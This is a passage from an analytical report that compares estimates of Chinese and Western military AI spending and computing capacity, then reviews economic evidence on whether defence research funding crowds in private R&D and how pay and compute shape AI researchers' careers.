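3. They took China's official defence budget for 2021, $209 billion, and assumed that 41 percent of it, or $86 billion, went on equipment. The 41 percent came from 2017, the last year for which China had published details.
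4. They multiplied $86 billion by 1.9 percent to get $1.6 billion.

The last step is weak because it treats a share of contracts as a share of spending. If an army signs 98 contracts for ships at $100 million each and two for software at $1 million each, software makes up 2 percent of the contracts but only 0.02 percent of the spending. The Chinese AI contracts were also small. The 205 that listed a price averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. Almost all of the $1.6 billion therefore comes from the multiplication rather than from contracts with known prices.

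Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and because much of the money for a new technology goes to research rather than equipment. These are good reasons to think the true figure is higher, but they do not prove it. The estimate also depends on whose contracts are counted. About one in 20 public equipment contracts from the PLA's five main service branches involved AI, and using that share would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion.

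Earlier CSET work estimated that China spent at most $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018. Fedasiuk and colleagues used that figure as the top of a range starting at $1.6 billion and concluded that China was probably spending about as much as the US military, which CSET repeats in its summary of the study. But the $1.6 billion is for equipment and the $2.7 billion is for research, so China could have spent both sums and exceeded the range's maximum. The study's looser conclusion, that spending was in the low billions of dollars, is easier to defend.

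CSET has since built a larger set of contracts but has not produced a new total. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed prices added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average. Between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, and their value rose 12.5 percent. The study reports a 16 percent increase in the number of notices, but its counts give 20 percent.

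The $535.5 million figure is more reliable than the older estimate because it is a sum of published prices, but it covers much less. It leaves out all classified purchases and is missing some notices from early 2023. The two figures therefore don't show that Chinese military AI spending has fallen. Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Those requests are good evidence of what the military wants from AI, particularly in command, intelligence and targeting, but not of what it spends.

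ChinaTechNews quoted the 2021 figure as recently as December 2026, but the current total is unknown. Applying the same percentages to China's 2026 defence budget would give about $2.2 billion. This adjusts only for the size of the budget, and AI's share of purchases has very likely grown since 2020.

### Dollars, purchasing power and budget shares

Even if one accepts the $1.6 billion estimate, China's rank against the US depends on how spending is measured. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. About a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so the combined American figure of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion is the fairer comparison.

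| Measure, about 2020 | China | United States | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars at market exchange rates | $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | United States |
| Purchasing power | $2.2–3.4 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | Unclear |
| Share of the defence budget | 0.8% | 0.3–0.6% | China |

Soldiers and engineers cost less in China, so market exchange rates understate what its military budget buys. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, convert different parts of China's 2024 budget at different rates. The 494 billion yuan for personnel is worth $68.7 billion at the market rate, but hiring the same people at American prices would cost $146.5 billion, or 2.1 times as much. For operations and training, the multiple is only 1.4. The purchasing-power row in the table applies these two multiples to the $1.6 billion.

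The right multiple for AI is uncertain. The higher one would suit a project that spends mostly on programmers, because Chinese wages are low. Low wages do little for a project that spends mostly on advanced chips, and US export controls may even make the best chips more expensive in China than elsewhere.

The last row divides the Chinese estimate by the official budget. For the US, it uses a budget of about $760 billion, calculated from Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that does research for the US military. The laboratory estimated China's 2020 military budget at roughly $500 billion, or 66 percent of the American one. A high share could mean that a military gives AI priority or that the rest of its budget is small.

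Estimates of China's total defence spending also differ. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), according to the ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, updated 2026). For 2025, when the official budget was about $247 billion, two research institutes estimated actual spending at $336 billion and $341 billion. The Pentagon has said actual spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget.

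Estimates that adjust for price differences are higher and vary more. Fravel and colleagues put Chinese defence spending in 2024 at $471 billion, or 36 percent of a broadly defined American total of $1.3 trillion. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* lists estimates ranging from a third to 87 percent of US spending.

The newest estimate, which covers only military equipment, comes from a consultancy called the Long Term Strategy Group. It calculated that China bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The group based its figure on what the US would have to pay for comparable systems. This is a reasonable way to compare what the two militaries get for their money, but it does not measure what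 the Chinese government pays. ChinaTechNews notes that Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, has warned against inflated assessments of Chinese military power.

Using $158 billion in the CSET calculation would raise the AI estimate from $1.6 billion to about $3 billion, without any new information about AI.

### The $569 billion research total

Comparisons of Chinese and American military research sometimes use a much larger number. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* says the Chinese government allocated $569 billion to "research and engineering" in a year. The article does not break the sum down by funder or field.

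The figure presumably covers all fields of research, including medicine, farming and energy. It cannot be a military AI budget, since it is more than twice China's entire official defence budget. It probably includes company spending, although Defense One describes it as government money. If the Chinese government had paid all of it, it would have spent more than three times as much on research as the US federal government, which paid for less than a fifth of the $937 billion of American R&D in 2023. The most likely American counterpart to the Chinese figure is the $937 billion total.

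It would be a mistake to compare China's $569 billion with the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI research, which would make China appear to spend 316 times as much as the US. The reverse comparison, between America's $937 billion and CSET's $1.6 billion figure for China, would make the US appear to spend almost 600 times as much as China.

### Chinese companies and computing power

American companies clearly spend more on AI than Chinese companies do. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* forecasts a 103 percent increase in 2026, which implies about $68 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone had about $360 billion in capital spending that year. The comparison is rough, because not all of the American spending is for AI and the Chinese figure may include state money, but these differences are too small to explain a gap of more than five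 to one.

Chinese firms also earn much less from AI. Radar Digital reports that their revenue from AI models is $10.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the planned investment. It also reports that an official Communist Party publication has warned about data centres without enough demand. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI.

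Even so, total AI investment in China is far larger than any plausible estimate of military AI spending. If military AI spending had tripled from CSET's estimate to $4.8 billion by 2025, total AI investment would still have been about 14 times as large. China resembles the US in this respect, despite the fusion policy.

Computing power is a useful check on these figures because it does not depend on exchange rates. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

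AI chips produce a great deal of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use. They left out one group of buildings with too little cooling for AI. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the four remaining buildings were operating. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held, and estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

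That was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which puts Horinger at about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The gap is due more to chips than to electricity. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*) and Colossus 2 about 946 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). In early November, Colossus 2, the American site, had 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger with less than six times the power. Huawei's chips are less efficient, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing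 power as Huawei.

Comparing only the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the US and China. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about eight times what Horinger holds and roughly a third of China's total.

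Horinger has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, four times CSET's figure for the Chinese military's AI purchases in one year. The PLA has good reason to want access to what companies build, and military-civil fusion is meant to provide it.

### The European Union, Britain, Israel and Ukraine

The EU has separate research programmes for military and civilian work. In its 2021 to 2027 budget, it originally gave the European Defence Fund just under €8 billion, about a third of it for research and the rest for developing equipment. Horizon Europe, the main civilian research programme, received €95.5 billion and may fund only civilian applications. The defence fund received about 8 percent of the two programmes' combined funding, while defence receives about half of federal R&D funding in the US.

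Both sums cover more than AI. The European Commission says it plans to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and a related programme, Digital Europe. The AI share of the defence fund is harder to separate, because AI is often one component of a drone, ship or command system.

The EU's common programmes are also small compared with national budgets. Member states spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the level of a decade earlier, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Bego says a growing share of this goes to new technology, including AI, but gives no amount for AI.

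Private investment in European military technology is growing fast from a low base. Bego cites an estimate that venture capital for dual-use AI in the EU rose by about 80 percent between 2024 and 2025. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all European NATO members combined.

These totals are uncertain because estimates conflict. Bego also cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the US and Europe together raised $7.7 billion in venture capital from January to October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. That would put the 2024 total below $3.9 billion for both regions, less than the $5.2 billion that Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund counted for Europe alone.

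Britain's Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion in 2025 for a "digital targeting web", a network that uses AI and other software to link sensors with weapons. The Treasury's spending review that year provided £2 billion for the government's civilian AI plan. Both sums cover several years and pay for much more than research. The military sum is for a single project, so Britain's total military AI funding is higher by an unknown amount.

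Israel's results in AI are better documented than its spending. Bego cites a ranking that places the country's AI industry as the seventh strongest in the world, although Israel is 29th in economic output and 97th in population. Many of its technology workers have served in the armed forces, which use AI heavily, so military training supports private companies in a way that research budgets would not record. The amount the Israeli armed forces spend on AI is unknown.

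Ukraine has allocated about $20 billion to military R&D this year, according to Defense One, which gives no source. That figure would be slightly more than the Pentagon's entire science and technology budget in 2022, so it probably includes a lot of weapons production. The AI share is unknown. Ukrainian drones are less autonomous than some accounts suggest. Bego notes that AI mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and keep control when Russian forces jam their signals.

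| Country and figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China, defence budget, 2026 | $276.7 billion | Official, but outside estimates are higher |
| China, military AI purchases, 2020 data | $1.6 billion a year | Estimate |
| China, priced public AI contracts, 2023–2024 | $535.5 million | Count of published prices |
| China, total AI investment, 2026 | $139 billion | Forecast |
| EU, European Defence Fund, 2021–2027 | Just under €8 billion | Official; AI share unknown |
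| EU, civilian AI programmes | About €1 billion a year | Official plan |
| UK, digital targeting web | Over £1 billion | Official plan; wider military total unknown |
| UK, civilian AI plan | £2 billion | Official plan |
| Israel, military AI | No figure | Unknown |
| Ukraine, military R&D | About $20 billion | Press report without a source; AI share unknown |

### Could defence spending help middle powers catch up?

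Bego argues that higher defence spending could help local AI companies. Armed forces are the main customers for military AI, so larger defence budgets give local start-ups a market. Because AI is dual-use, a method developed for a drone may later be useful in a factory or on an oil rig. Successful firms also attract engineers and investors to a city, and other companies can then hire from the same pool. Silicon Valley grew partly through defence contracts in this way, and Bego presents South Korea as a more recent success. Countries at war can also test products in combat and revise them quickly. Several reports have found that Ukrainian drone and AI systems routinely outperform Western ones.

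Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative, acknowledges that Europe still lacks large investments in mature companies, and leaves aside the possibility that someone will develop artificial general intelligence. Bego also distinguishes between developing the most advanced AI, spreading AI through an economy, and finding new uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better at the last two.

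The cost of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, supports that distinction. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. That is more than four times the $7.7 billion that defence start-ups in the US and Europe raised in ten months of 2025. One of Europe's newest defence funds, which Bego mentions as a sign of progress, has about €500 million, less than 2 percent of the site's cost.

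One such data centre would cost a little under a tenth of the EU countries' combined annual defence spending, so European governments could afford it if they gave up something else. Keeping up would be harder, because the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of construction to full operation. If Europe took as long to build a data centre that matched today's largest, the world's largest would have about 11 times as much capacity by the time Europe's was fully operational, assuming the trend continued.

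China has more to spend than any middle power but still cannot obtain enough advanced chips, so money is not the only obstacle. European countries and South Korea can buy from Nvidia more easily, but they would be competing with five American companies that already own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Bego's case is much stronger for products that do not need a frontier model of their own. A program that keeps a drone on target when its radio link fails has to run on a small, cheap chip, and combat data may help it more than a larger data centre would. Ukraine and Israel have both succeeded with such products, but they are weaker evidence that military spending alone is enough, because Ukraine has had to fight for its survival and Israel has sent technically trained conscripts into its companies for decades.

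Middle powers might get closer to the frontier, even without spending more on defence, if investors lost confidence in AI. Bego thinks a fall in the value of AI companies could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper, openly available ones.

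## Does military money add to private research or displace it?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that government research money, much of it military, has generally led companies in rich countries to spend more on research. On average, a 10 percent increase in public research money led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in private research spending. Economists call this crowding in, and they call the opposite, when public money leads companies to do less research, crowding out. The result may not hold for AI, because AI companies spend so much more than the military and because both need researchers and chips that are in short supply.

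### How public money can displace private research

Most research money pays salaries, and physicists and AI researchers take years to train. If a government suddenly spends more on research, employers have few extra specialists to hire and may bid up the pay of existing ones. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data to show that federal research spending raised pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the findings, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these raises, which makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

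Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, who all work for companies and earn $100,000 a year. Companies spend $100 million a year on them. The government then starts spending $20 million a year on research in the same field. If nobody new can enter the field and companies keep spending the same amount, pay rises to $120,000. The government gets about 167 researchers and the companies keep 833. Total research spending has gone up 20 percent, but the amount of research has not changed.

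Private research spending can even rise while the number of private researchers falls. If the companies add $10 million to their budgets to retain staff, pay rises to $130,000 and they keep about 846 people. Their research spending has then risen 10 percent, which looks like crowding in, but they have 15 percent fewer researchers than before.

Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well government research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay the higher wages, so they too do less research.

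This argument is strongest in the short run, because higher pay attracts students over time. Researchers can move from other industries or countries much sooner. How much private research the government displaces depends on how easily researchers can move.

### How public money can add to it

Public money can pay for things that a company then uses in its own projects. A company might expect a commercial product to earn $8 million, before counting the cost of the $10 million laboratory needed to develop it. If a military contract pays for the laboratory, the product becomes worth developing. Military money can also train people who later work in private companies. James and Janet Baker, for example, worked on speech recognition with military money before they founded Dragon Systems.

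Knowledge also spreads between companies when researchers publish their results or change jobs. This can encourage other companies to do more research, though some may do less because they can copy the results for free. Secrecy limits the spread of military research in particular.

Some companies have promising ideas but cannot raise the money to pursue them, because lenders and investors find research hard to judge. A government contract can provide that money. It can also be a sign that the government will buy the finished product, which gives the company a reason to invest its own money. In that case, much of the extra private research may be on weapons, so military funding can increase private research without increasing civilian research.

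### Evidence from 26 industries

The working-paper version of *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019, revised 2020) explains the method in detail. The researchers collected data on 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. They then estimated how much companies' own research spending changed the year after the government paid for more research in the same industry. They counted only research that companies carried out, so the estimate excludes government grants to universities.

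The equation is:

ln R(i,k,t) = α ln S(i,k,t−1) + β ln Y(i,k,t) + λX(k,t) + d(i,k) + d(i,t) + υ(i,k,t)

- i, k and t stand for the industry, the country and the year.
- R is research that companies carry out and pay for themselves.
- S is research that companies carry out and the government pays for, one year earlier.
- Y is the industry's output.
- X covers national conditions, such as the size of the economy and its long-run trend.
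- d(i,k) allows for lasting differences, such as French aerospace companies always doing a lot of research.
- d(i,t) allows for events that affect an industry in every country, such as a worldwide telecoms boom.
- υ is everything else that affects private research.

The number of interest is α, the percentage by which private research changes when public research money rises 1 percent. It is an elasticity because the equation uses logarithms (ln). A positive α means that public money adds to private research (crowding in), and a negative α means that it displaces private research (crowding out).

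Governments do not hand out research money at random, which makes α hard to estimate. If they tend to help struggling industries, public money will rise as private research falls, and the estimate of its effect will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they favour thriving industries.

Moretti and colleagues therefore looked for changes in public money that had little to do with an industry's prospects. They chose defence because defence budgets change mostly for political and military reasons, such as wars, terrorist attacks and elections. They took each country's total defence research budget and estimated how much would go to each industry, using the previous year's American and French shares. When Japan's defence research budget goes up, for example, the predicted amount rises a lot for aerospace and very little for textiles. They then estimated α using only the changes in public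 money that followed this prediction, which economists call an instrumental variable.

Their preferred estimate of α is 0.518, so 10 percent more public money leads to about 5 percent more private research spending the following year. A simple correlation gives only 0.143. It may be lower because governments tended to support struggling industries, or because errors in the data weaken the correlation.

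The evidence that military money crowds in private research is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 0.518 runs from about 0.12 to 0.92. The estimate stays close to 0.5 after accounting for tax credits, company taxes and public money for universities, and it is 0.56 without the US and 0.54 without France. It rises to 0.78 if each country's long-run trend is allowed to curve.

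The most serious objection is that defence budgets could also affect private research by leading firms to expect more military orders. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, aircraft makers may have done more research only because they expected to sell more military planes. To test this, Moretti and colleagues checked whether military purchases other than research, or spending on soldiers' pay, predicted private research. They found no clear link with either, but say they cannot completely rule out that expected orders explain part of the result.

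French data made it possible to compare the same company before and after it received public research money. The data come from an official survey from 1980 to 2015 that covers more than 12,000 companies with usable data. The elasticity for individual companies was 0.119, much lower than the 0.346 for whole French industries, and its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. The difference may mean that when a company gets public money, its rivals also do more research.

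A study of US states by Pallante, Russo and Roventini also found a lower elasticity for military research money, between 0.11 and 0.14, according to *Fact of the Week*, a series from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. All these estimates are positive, but the highest is about five times the lowest.

### What an extra public dollar brings

It is easy to mistake an elasticity for an amount of money. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reported the 0.518 estimate as an additional 52 cents of private research for every dollar of defence research. That would be correct only if companies and the government spent the same amount. The general formula is:

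private dollars added per public dollar = elasticity × (private research ÷ public research)

If the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $1 billion, an extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase in public money. With an elasticity of 0.5, private research rises 0.5 percent, or $5 million, which is $5 for each extra public dollar.

Moretti and colleagues use American aerospace in 2002 as an example. The government paid for $4,306 million of research in the industry, of which about $3,026 million, or 70 percent, was for defence. Companies spent $5,349 million of their own. If private research falls by 0.518 percent for each 1 percent cut in government funding, removing the defence money would have reduced it by 36 percent, or $1,948 million. Each defence dollar therefore added about 64 cents of private research.

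That calculation treats a 70 percent cut as 70 separate cuts of 1 percent of the original amount. If the elasticity instead stays constant throughout the cut, private research falls by about $2.5 billion, or 82 cents per defence dollar. Both figures are hypothetical, because the government did not withdraw the money.

The table applies the formula to the other cases for which the working paper gives enough detail.

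| Case | Elasticity | Private research per unit of public research | Private money added per unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | 0.518 | 1.2 | $0.64 |
| Average French company in the survey | 0.119 | 7.1 | €0.85 |
| US research as a whole, 2016 | 0.56 | 3.1 | $1.72 |
| Average industry in the OECD data | 0.518 | 11.5 | $6 |

Aerospace and the average OECD industry have the same elasticity, but a public dollar appears to bring in nine times as much private money in the average industry. This difference is entirely because the government pays for a smaller share of the average industry's research.

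The figure for an actual military build-up is much lower. US defence research spending rose 52 percent, from $46 billion in 2001 to $70 billion in 2004. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised government-funded research in companies by 4.8 percent and private research by 2.5 percent. Based on their figures for business research and the size of the economy, the increase in private research would be about $4 billion, or less than 20 cents for each extra dollar of defence research spending.

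The figure is low because the 52 percent increase in the defence research budget led to only a small increase in public money for companies. Errors in the predicted defence amounts probably make the link between the two look weaker than it was, so 20 cents may be too low. Still, the effect of raising a defence budget is much less certain than the $6 in the table suggests.

They also estimate that private research in the US is $85 billion higher than it would be without any government-funded defence research. This figure is even less certain, because the US came nowhere near abolishing defence research during the years they studied.

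Moretti and colleagues do not conclude that countries should spend more on defence research. They did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, which might bring in more private money. They also did not subtract the cost of the taxes that fund it, or the benefits of what the government might have bought instead.

### Did companies hire more researchers or pay them more?

More private spending does not necessarily mean more research, as Goolsbee argued, so Moretti and colleagues also looked at the number and pay of companies' research staff.

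In the OECD data, 10 percent more public money was associated with about 1 percent more research staff and 0.7 percent higher pay. The study interprets the larger increase in staff as a sign that researchers can move into an industry fairly easily. But higher pay accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in companies' research payrolls, so Goolsbee's explanation could still account for a good part of that growth.

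These results are correlations. The causal estimates, based on predicted defence spending, are that 10 percent more public money raises staff numbers by 1.4 percent and pay by 1.7 percent, but the margins of error are so wide that neither effect can be distinguished from zero.

In the French company data, 10 percent more public money raised research staff by an estimated 1.1 percent and pay by only 0.3 percent. This suggests more hiring, but Moretti and colleagues consider the estimates too imprecise for firm conclusions. The results for whole French industries also show a large increase in staff, but the working paper gives identical staff figures for the correlation and the causal estimate, probably because of a copying error.

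Moretti and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in industries where research spending had risen. This is some evidence that the extra private spending was not just higher pay or ordinary expenses relabelled as research to qualify for public money, since relabelling would not make a company more productive. The researchers estimate that the increase in US defence research after 2001 added only 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

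### Effects in other countries

Public research money can also increase private research abroad. If the US government pays for more research in its chemical industry, German chemical companies may learn from the results or hire people who worked on the research. They may also spend more on their own research for fear of falling behind.

Moretti and colleagues tested whether other countries' public research money affects private research at home by adding that money to their equation. They gave more weight to countries that were closer or more similar to the home country, and tried several measures of closeness. When they used income per person, 10 percent more public money in the other countries went with 1.5 percent more private research at home. The figure was 4 percent for geographical distance and 9 percent for similarity in the kinds of technology that companies patent. They found no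 clear effect when they used education levels. These percentages are for an increase across all the other countries together, so an increase in one country would usually have a smaller effect.

By contrast, when companies in technologically similar countries spent more of their own money on research, companies at home spent less. Moretti and colleagues suggest that government funding has a different effect because governments may require researchers to publish their results, or may fund more basic research, which other companies can use more widely.

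The evidence for these international effects is weaker than for effects at home. Moretti and colleagues used predicted defence spending to isolate changes in a country's own public research funding, but not in other countries' funding. Governments may have increased funding at the same time because they all saw the same opportunity, in which case companies would have spent more anyway. The results also cannot show whether companies were learning from foreign research or racing to match it, which matters for whether competition in AI is zero-sum.

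### How the military asks for research

Whether military money attracts private money also depends on how much freedom companies have to choose what they work on. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of US Air Force competition within Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that pays small companies to do research.

In a conventional competition, the Air Force describes exactly what it wants. One call asked for a tough, affordable coating that conducts electricity and could replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which a company can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need. A first-stage open award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for a conventional one.

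It would be misleading just to compare winners with losers, because the winners probably had better ideas to begin with. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), the manuscript version of the study, describes how they dealt with this:

1. Three evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects.
2. The Air Force ranked the proposals and gave awards from the top down until the money for that competition ran out.
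3. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. Such companies had similar scores, so later differences between them were probably due to the award.

The main results cover 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of getting venture capital by 12 points, and of having a patent by 8.9 points. These effects are large. For comparison, only about 7 percent of the companies in the sample raised venture capital after applying.

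Conventional awards produced no such gains, although they were three times as large. Companies that won them were more likely to win further SBIR awards, so the programme seems to have encouraged some companies to rely on research contracts without selling a product.

Two results suggest that the freedom to choose a topic matters in itself, and that the difference is not due only to the companies that open competitions attracted, which were younger and more often in places such as Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped companies that had previously entered conventional competitions. Within the conventional programme, awards for less specific topics led to more patents.

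They think open awards work partly by showing investors that the military is interested in a company's product. Anduril received its first US government contract, an open award, in 2019, and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Its case illustrates this effect well but is weak evidence for it, because Anduril already had venture capital and might well have grown without the award.

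The study shows that an open award helps the company that wins it, which is not quite the same as crowding in private research. If a venture capital firm has $50 million to invest and chooses an award winner over another start-up, total private investment does not change. Venture capital also pays for marketing and factories, not just research. Two of the researchers had ties to the Pentagon. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to carry out the study. These ties are a reason for some caution, though the researchers did report that the Air Force's older programme had failed to produce new technology.

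### What this means for AI

Neither the OECD study nor the Air Force study estimates the effect of military money on AI research. The OECD data end in 2009, before the current boom, and have no separate industry category for AI. The French survey includes thousands of software and data companies, but only 115 of them received defence research money in 36 years.

One could try to apply the OECD result to AI anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies spend $200 billion a year on AI research and the military spends $2 billion. Companies then spend 100 times as much, and multiplying 100 by 0.518 gives about $52 of private research for each extra military dollar. By this calculation, a $1 billion increase in military spending would lead companies to spend about $52 billion more.

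This is not credible, because the Pentagon would be causing a huge increase in company research with an amount the companies would barely notice. The formula's answers also become more absurd as military spending falls. If military spending were $2 million, each extra dollar would supposedly bring more than $50,000 in company research.

The formula fails because it assumes that a 1 percent increase in public money has the same percentage effect whether the government pays for half of an industry's research or almost none of it. The figure of 0.518 is an average across the countries in the OECD data. It does not show that the effect was equally large in those with very little public funding, such as Japan, where companies paid for about 70 times as much of their research as the government did.

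The $52 figure also leaves out civilian money, although the OECD estimate covers all government-funded research in companies. Moretti and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.15 for defence money alone in French industries, which would lower the figure to $15. That is still far too high to believe for companies that already have more than enough reason to invest in AI.

More modest assumptions give a better idea of the likely effect. If the military's $2 billion displaced private research dollar for dollar, companies would do 1 percent less research. If each military dollar brought in 64 cents of private research spending, as in aerospace, they would do about 0.6 percent more. Either way, military research money on this scale would make little difference to total private AI research in the next few years.

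Military funding could have a larger effect on private research over several decades. For example, companies later drew staff and ideas from the university centres that ARPA had built up. An estimate that measures company spending one year after government spending, and leaves out university grants, would miss most of that effect.

Military money probably also matters more to companies with few other sources of funding. Google can pay for its laboratories without research grants, and a $2 million commitment from the Pentagon is unlikely to change OpenAI's research budget. A start-up that makes navigation software for drones may have no other large customer and no easy way to raise money. Military money seems most likely to add to private research at companies like this, and the Air Force results suggest that the effect is stronger when they can propose their own ideas.

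Even then, the private money may not be well spent, as investors in the LISP computer makers of the 1980s found.

Military funding is more likely to displace private research when the military and companies need the same scarce people. Companies offer leading AI researchers far more than government salaries, so military projects may fail to hire any of them. Those projects would then displace little private research, but they would also achieve less. The military could compete more effectively by paying companies to do the work, but those companies might then move their researchers from commercial projects to military ones.

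The largest displacement could come from buying chips. The Pentagon has requested $46 billion for AI computing over several years, equal to about 13 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. Estimates of the effect of research money do not apply to this request. If chipmakers could not increase production quickly enough, companies would pay more for chips or wait longer for them, much as they paid more for engineers in Goolsbee's study. With several years' notice, chipmakers could build more factories, and the effect would be smaller.

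## How do pay, computing power and grants steer AI researchers' careers?

The military and companies compete for the same scarce AI researchers, and companies hire most of them. Of those who earned AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 65 percent went to industry and 2 percent to government. Companies pay their top researchers about five times what the best-paid academics earn, and they own far more computing power than universities. The main studies measure the pay gap well but do not separate its effect on careers from that of computing power. Researchers who stay at universities depend on grants, and the Pentagon is the largest federal funder of university computing research.

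### Four jobs compared

A new PhD in the US might choose between a university post funded by a military grant, a government laboratory, a company that builds frontier models, and a start-up that sells to the armed forces. The table lists the usual conditions of each job, though all have exceptions.

| Job | Pay | Computing | Publishing | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University post on a military grant | About $63,000 for a new postdoc, $128,000 for a new assistant professor | Small campus clusters or rented time | Usually free | Usually open to foreigners |
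| Government laboratory | Usually under $200,000 | Varies; a few laboratories own supercomputers | After official review; classified work stays secret | Usually citizens only, often with a clearance |
| Frontier AI company | Up to millions of dollars for the most sought-after people | The largest clusters in the world | The company decides | Open to foreigners with a work visa, except on some military projects |
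| Defence start-up | Salary plus shares of uncertain value | Mostly rented | Limited by commercial secrecy and export rules | Often citizens or permanent residents; clearance for classified work |

The university figures are 2025 medians for nine months of work, from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, a survey of computing departments. (A postdoc is a temporary research job for someone who has just finished a PhD.) Professors can often use grants to pay themselves for the summer as well as to fund their laboratories. Three extra months at the same rate would raise $128,000 to about $171,000. Professorships are also scarce. The survey counted 259 newly hired assistant professors in the US, or about one for every eight computing doctorates that American departments reported that year.

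Few graduates get the offers that make the news. Fortune (2025) quotes Bari, a New York University academic, describing companies "offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment". But a survey reported in *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) projected an average starting salary of only $121,667 for computer science PhDs in 2026, down 4.2 percent in a year. That is slightly less than a new assistant professor earns in nine months. The projection covers all of computer science and probably leaves out shares, which can make up much of the pay at a technology company.

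The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in ordinary salaries. Federal agencies funded $2.6 billion of computing research at universities in fiscal year 2024, including salaries and equipment. That is about 7 percent of the cost of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal could give military laboratories much more computing power, but Congress has not funded it. A defence start-up may need less computing power if its software has to run on a small chip inside a drone.

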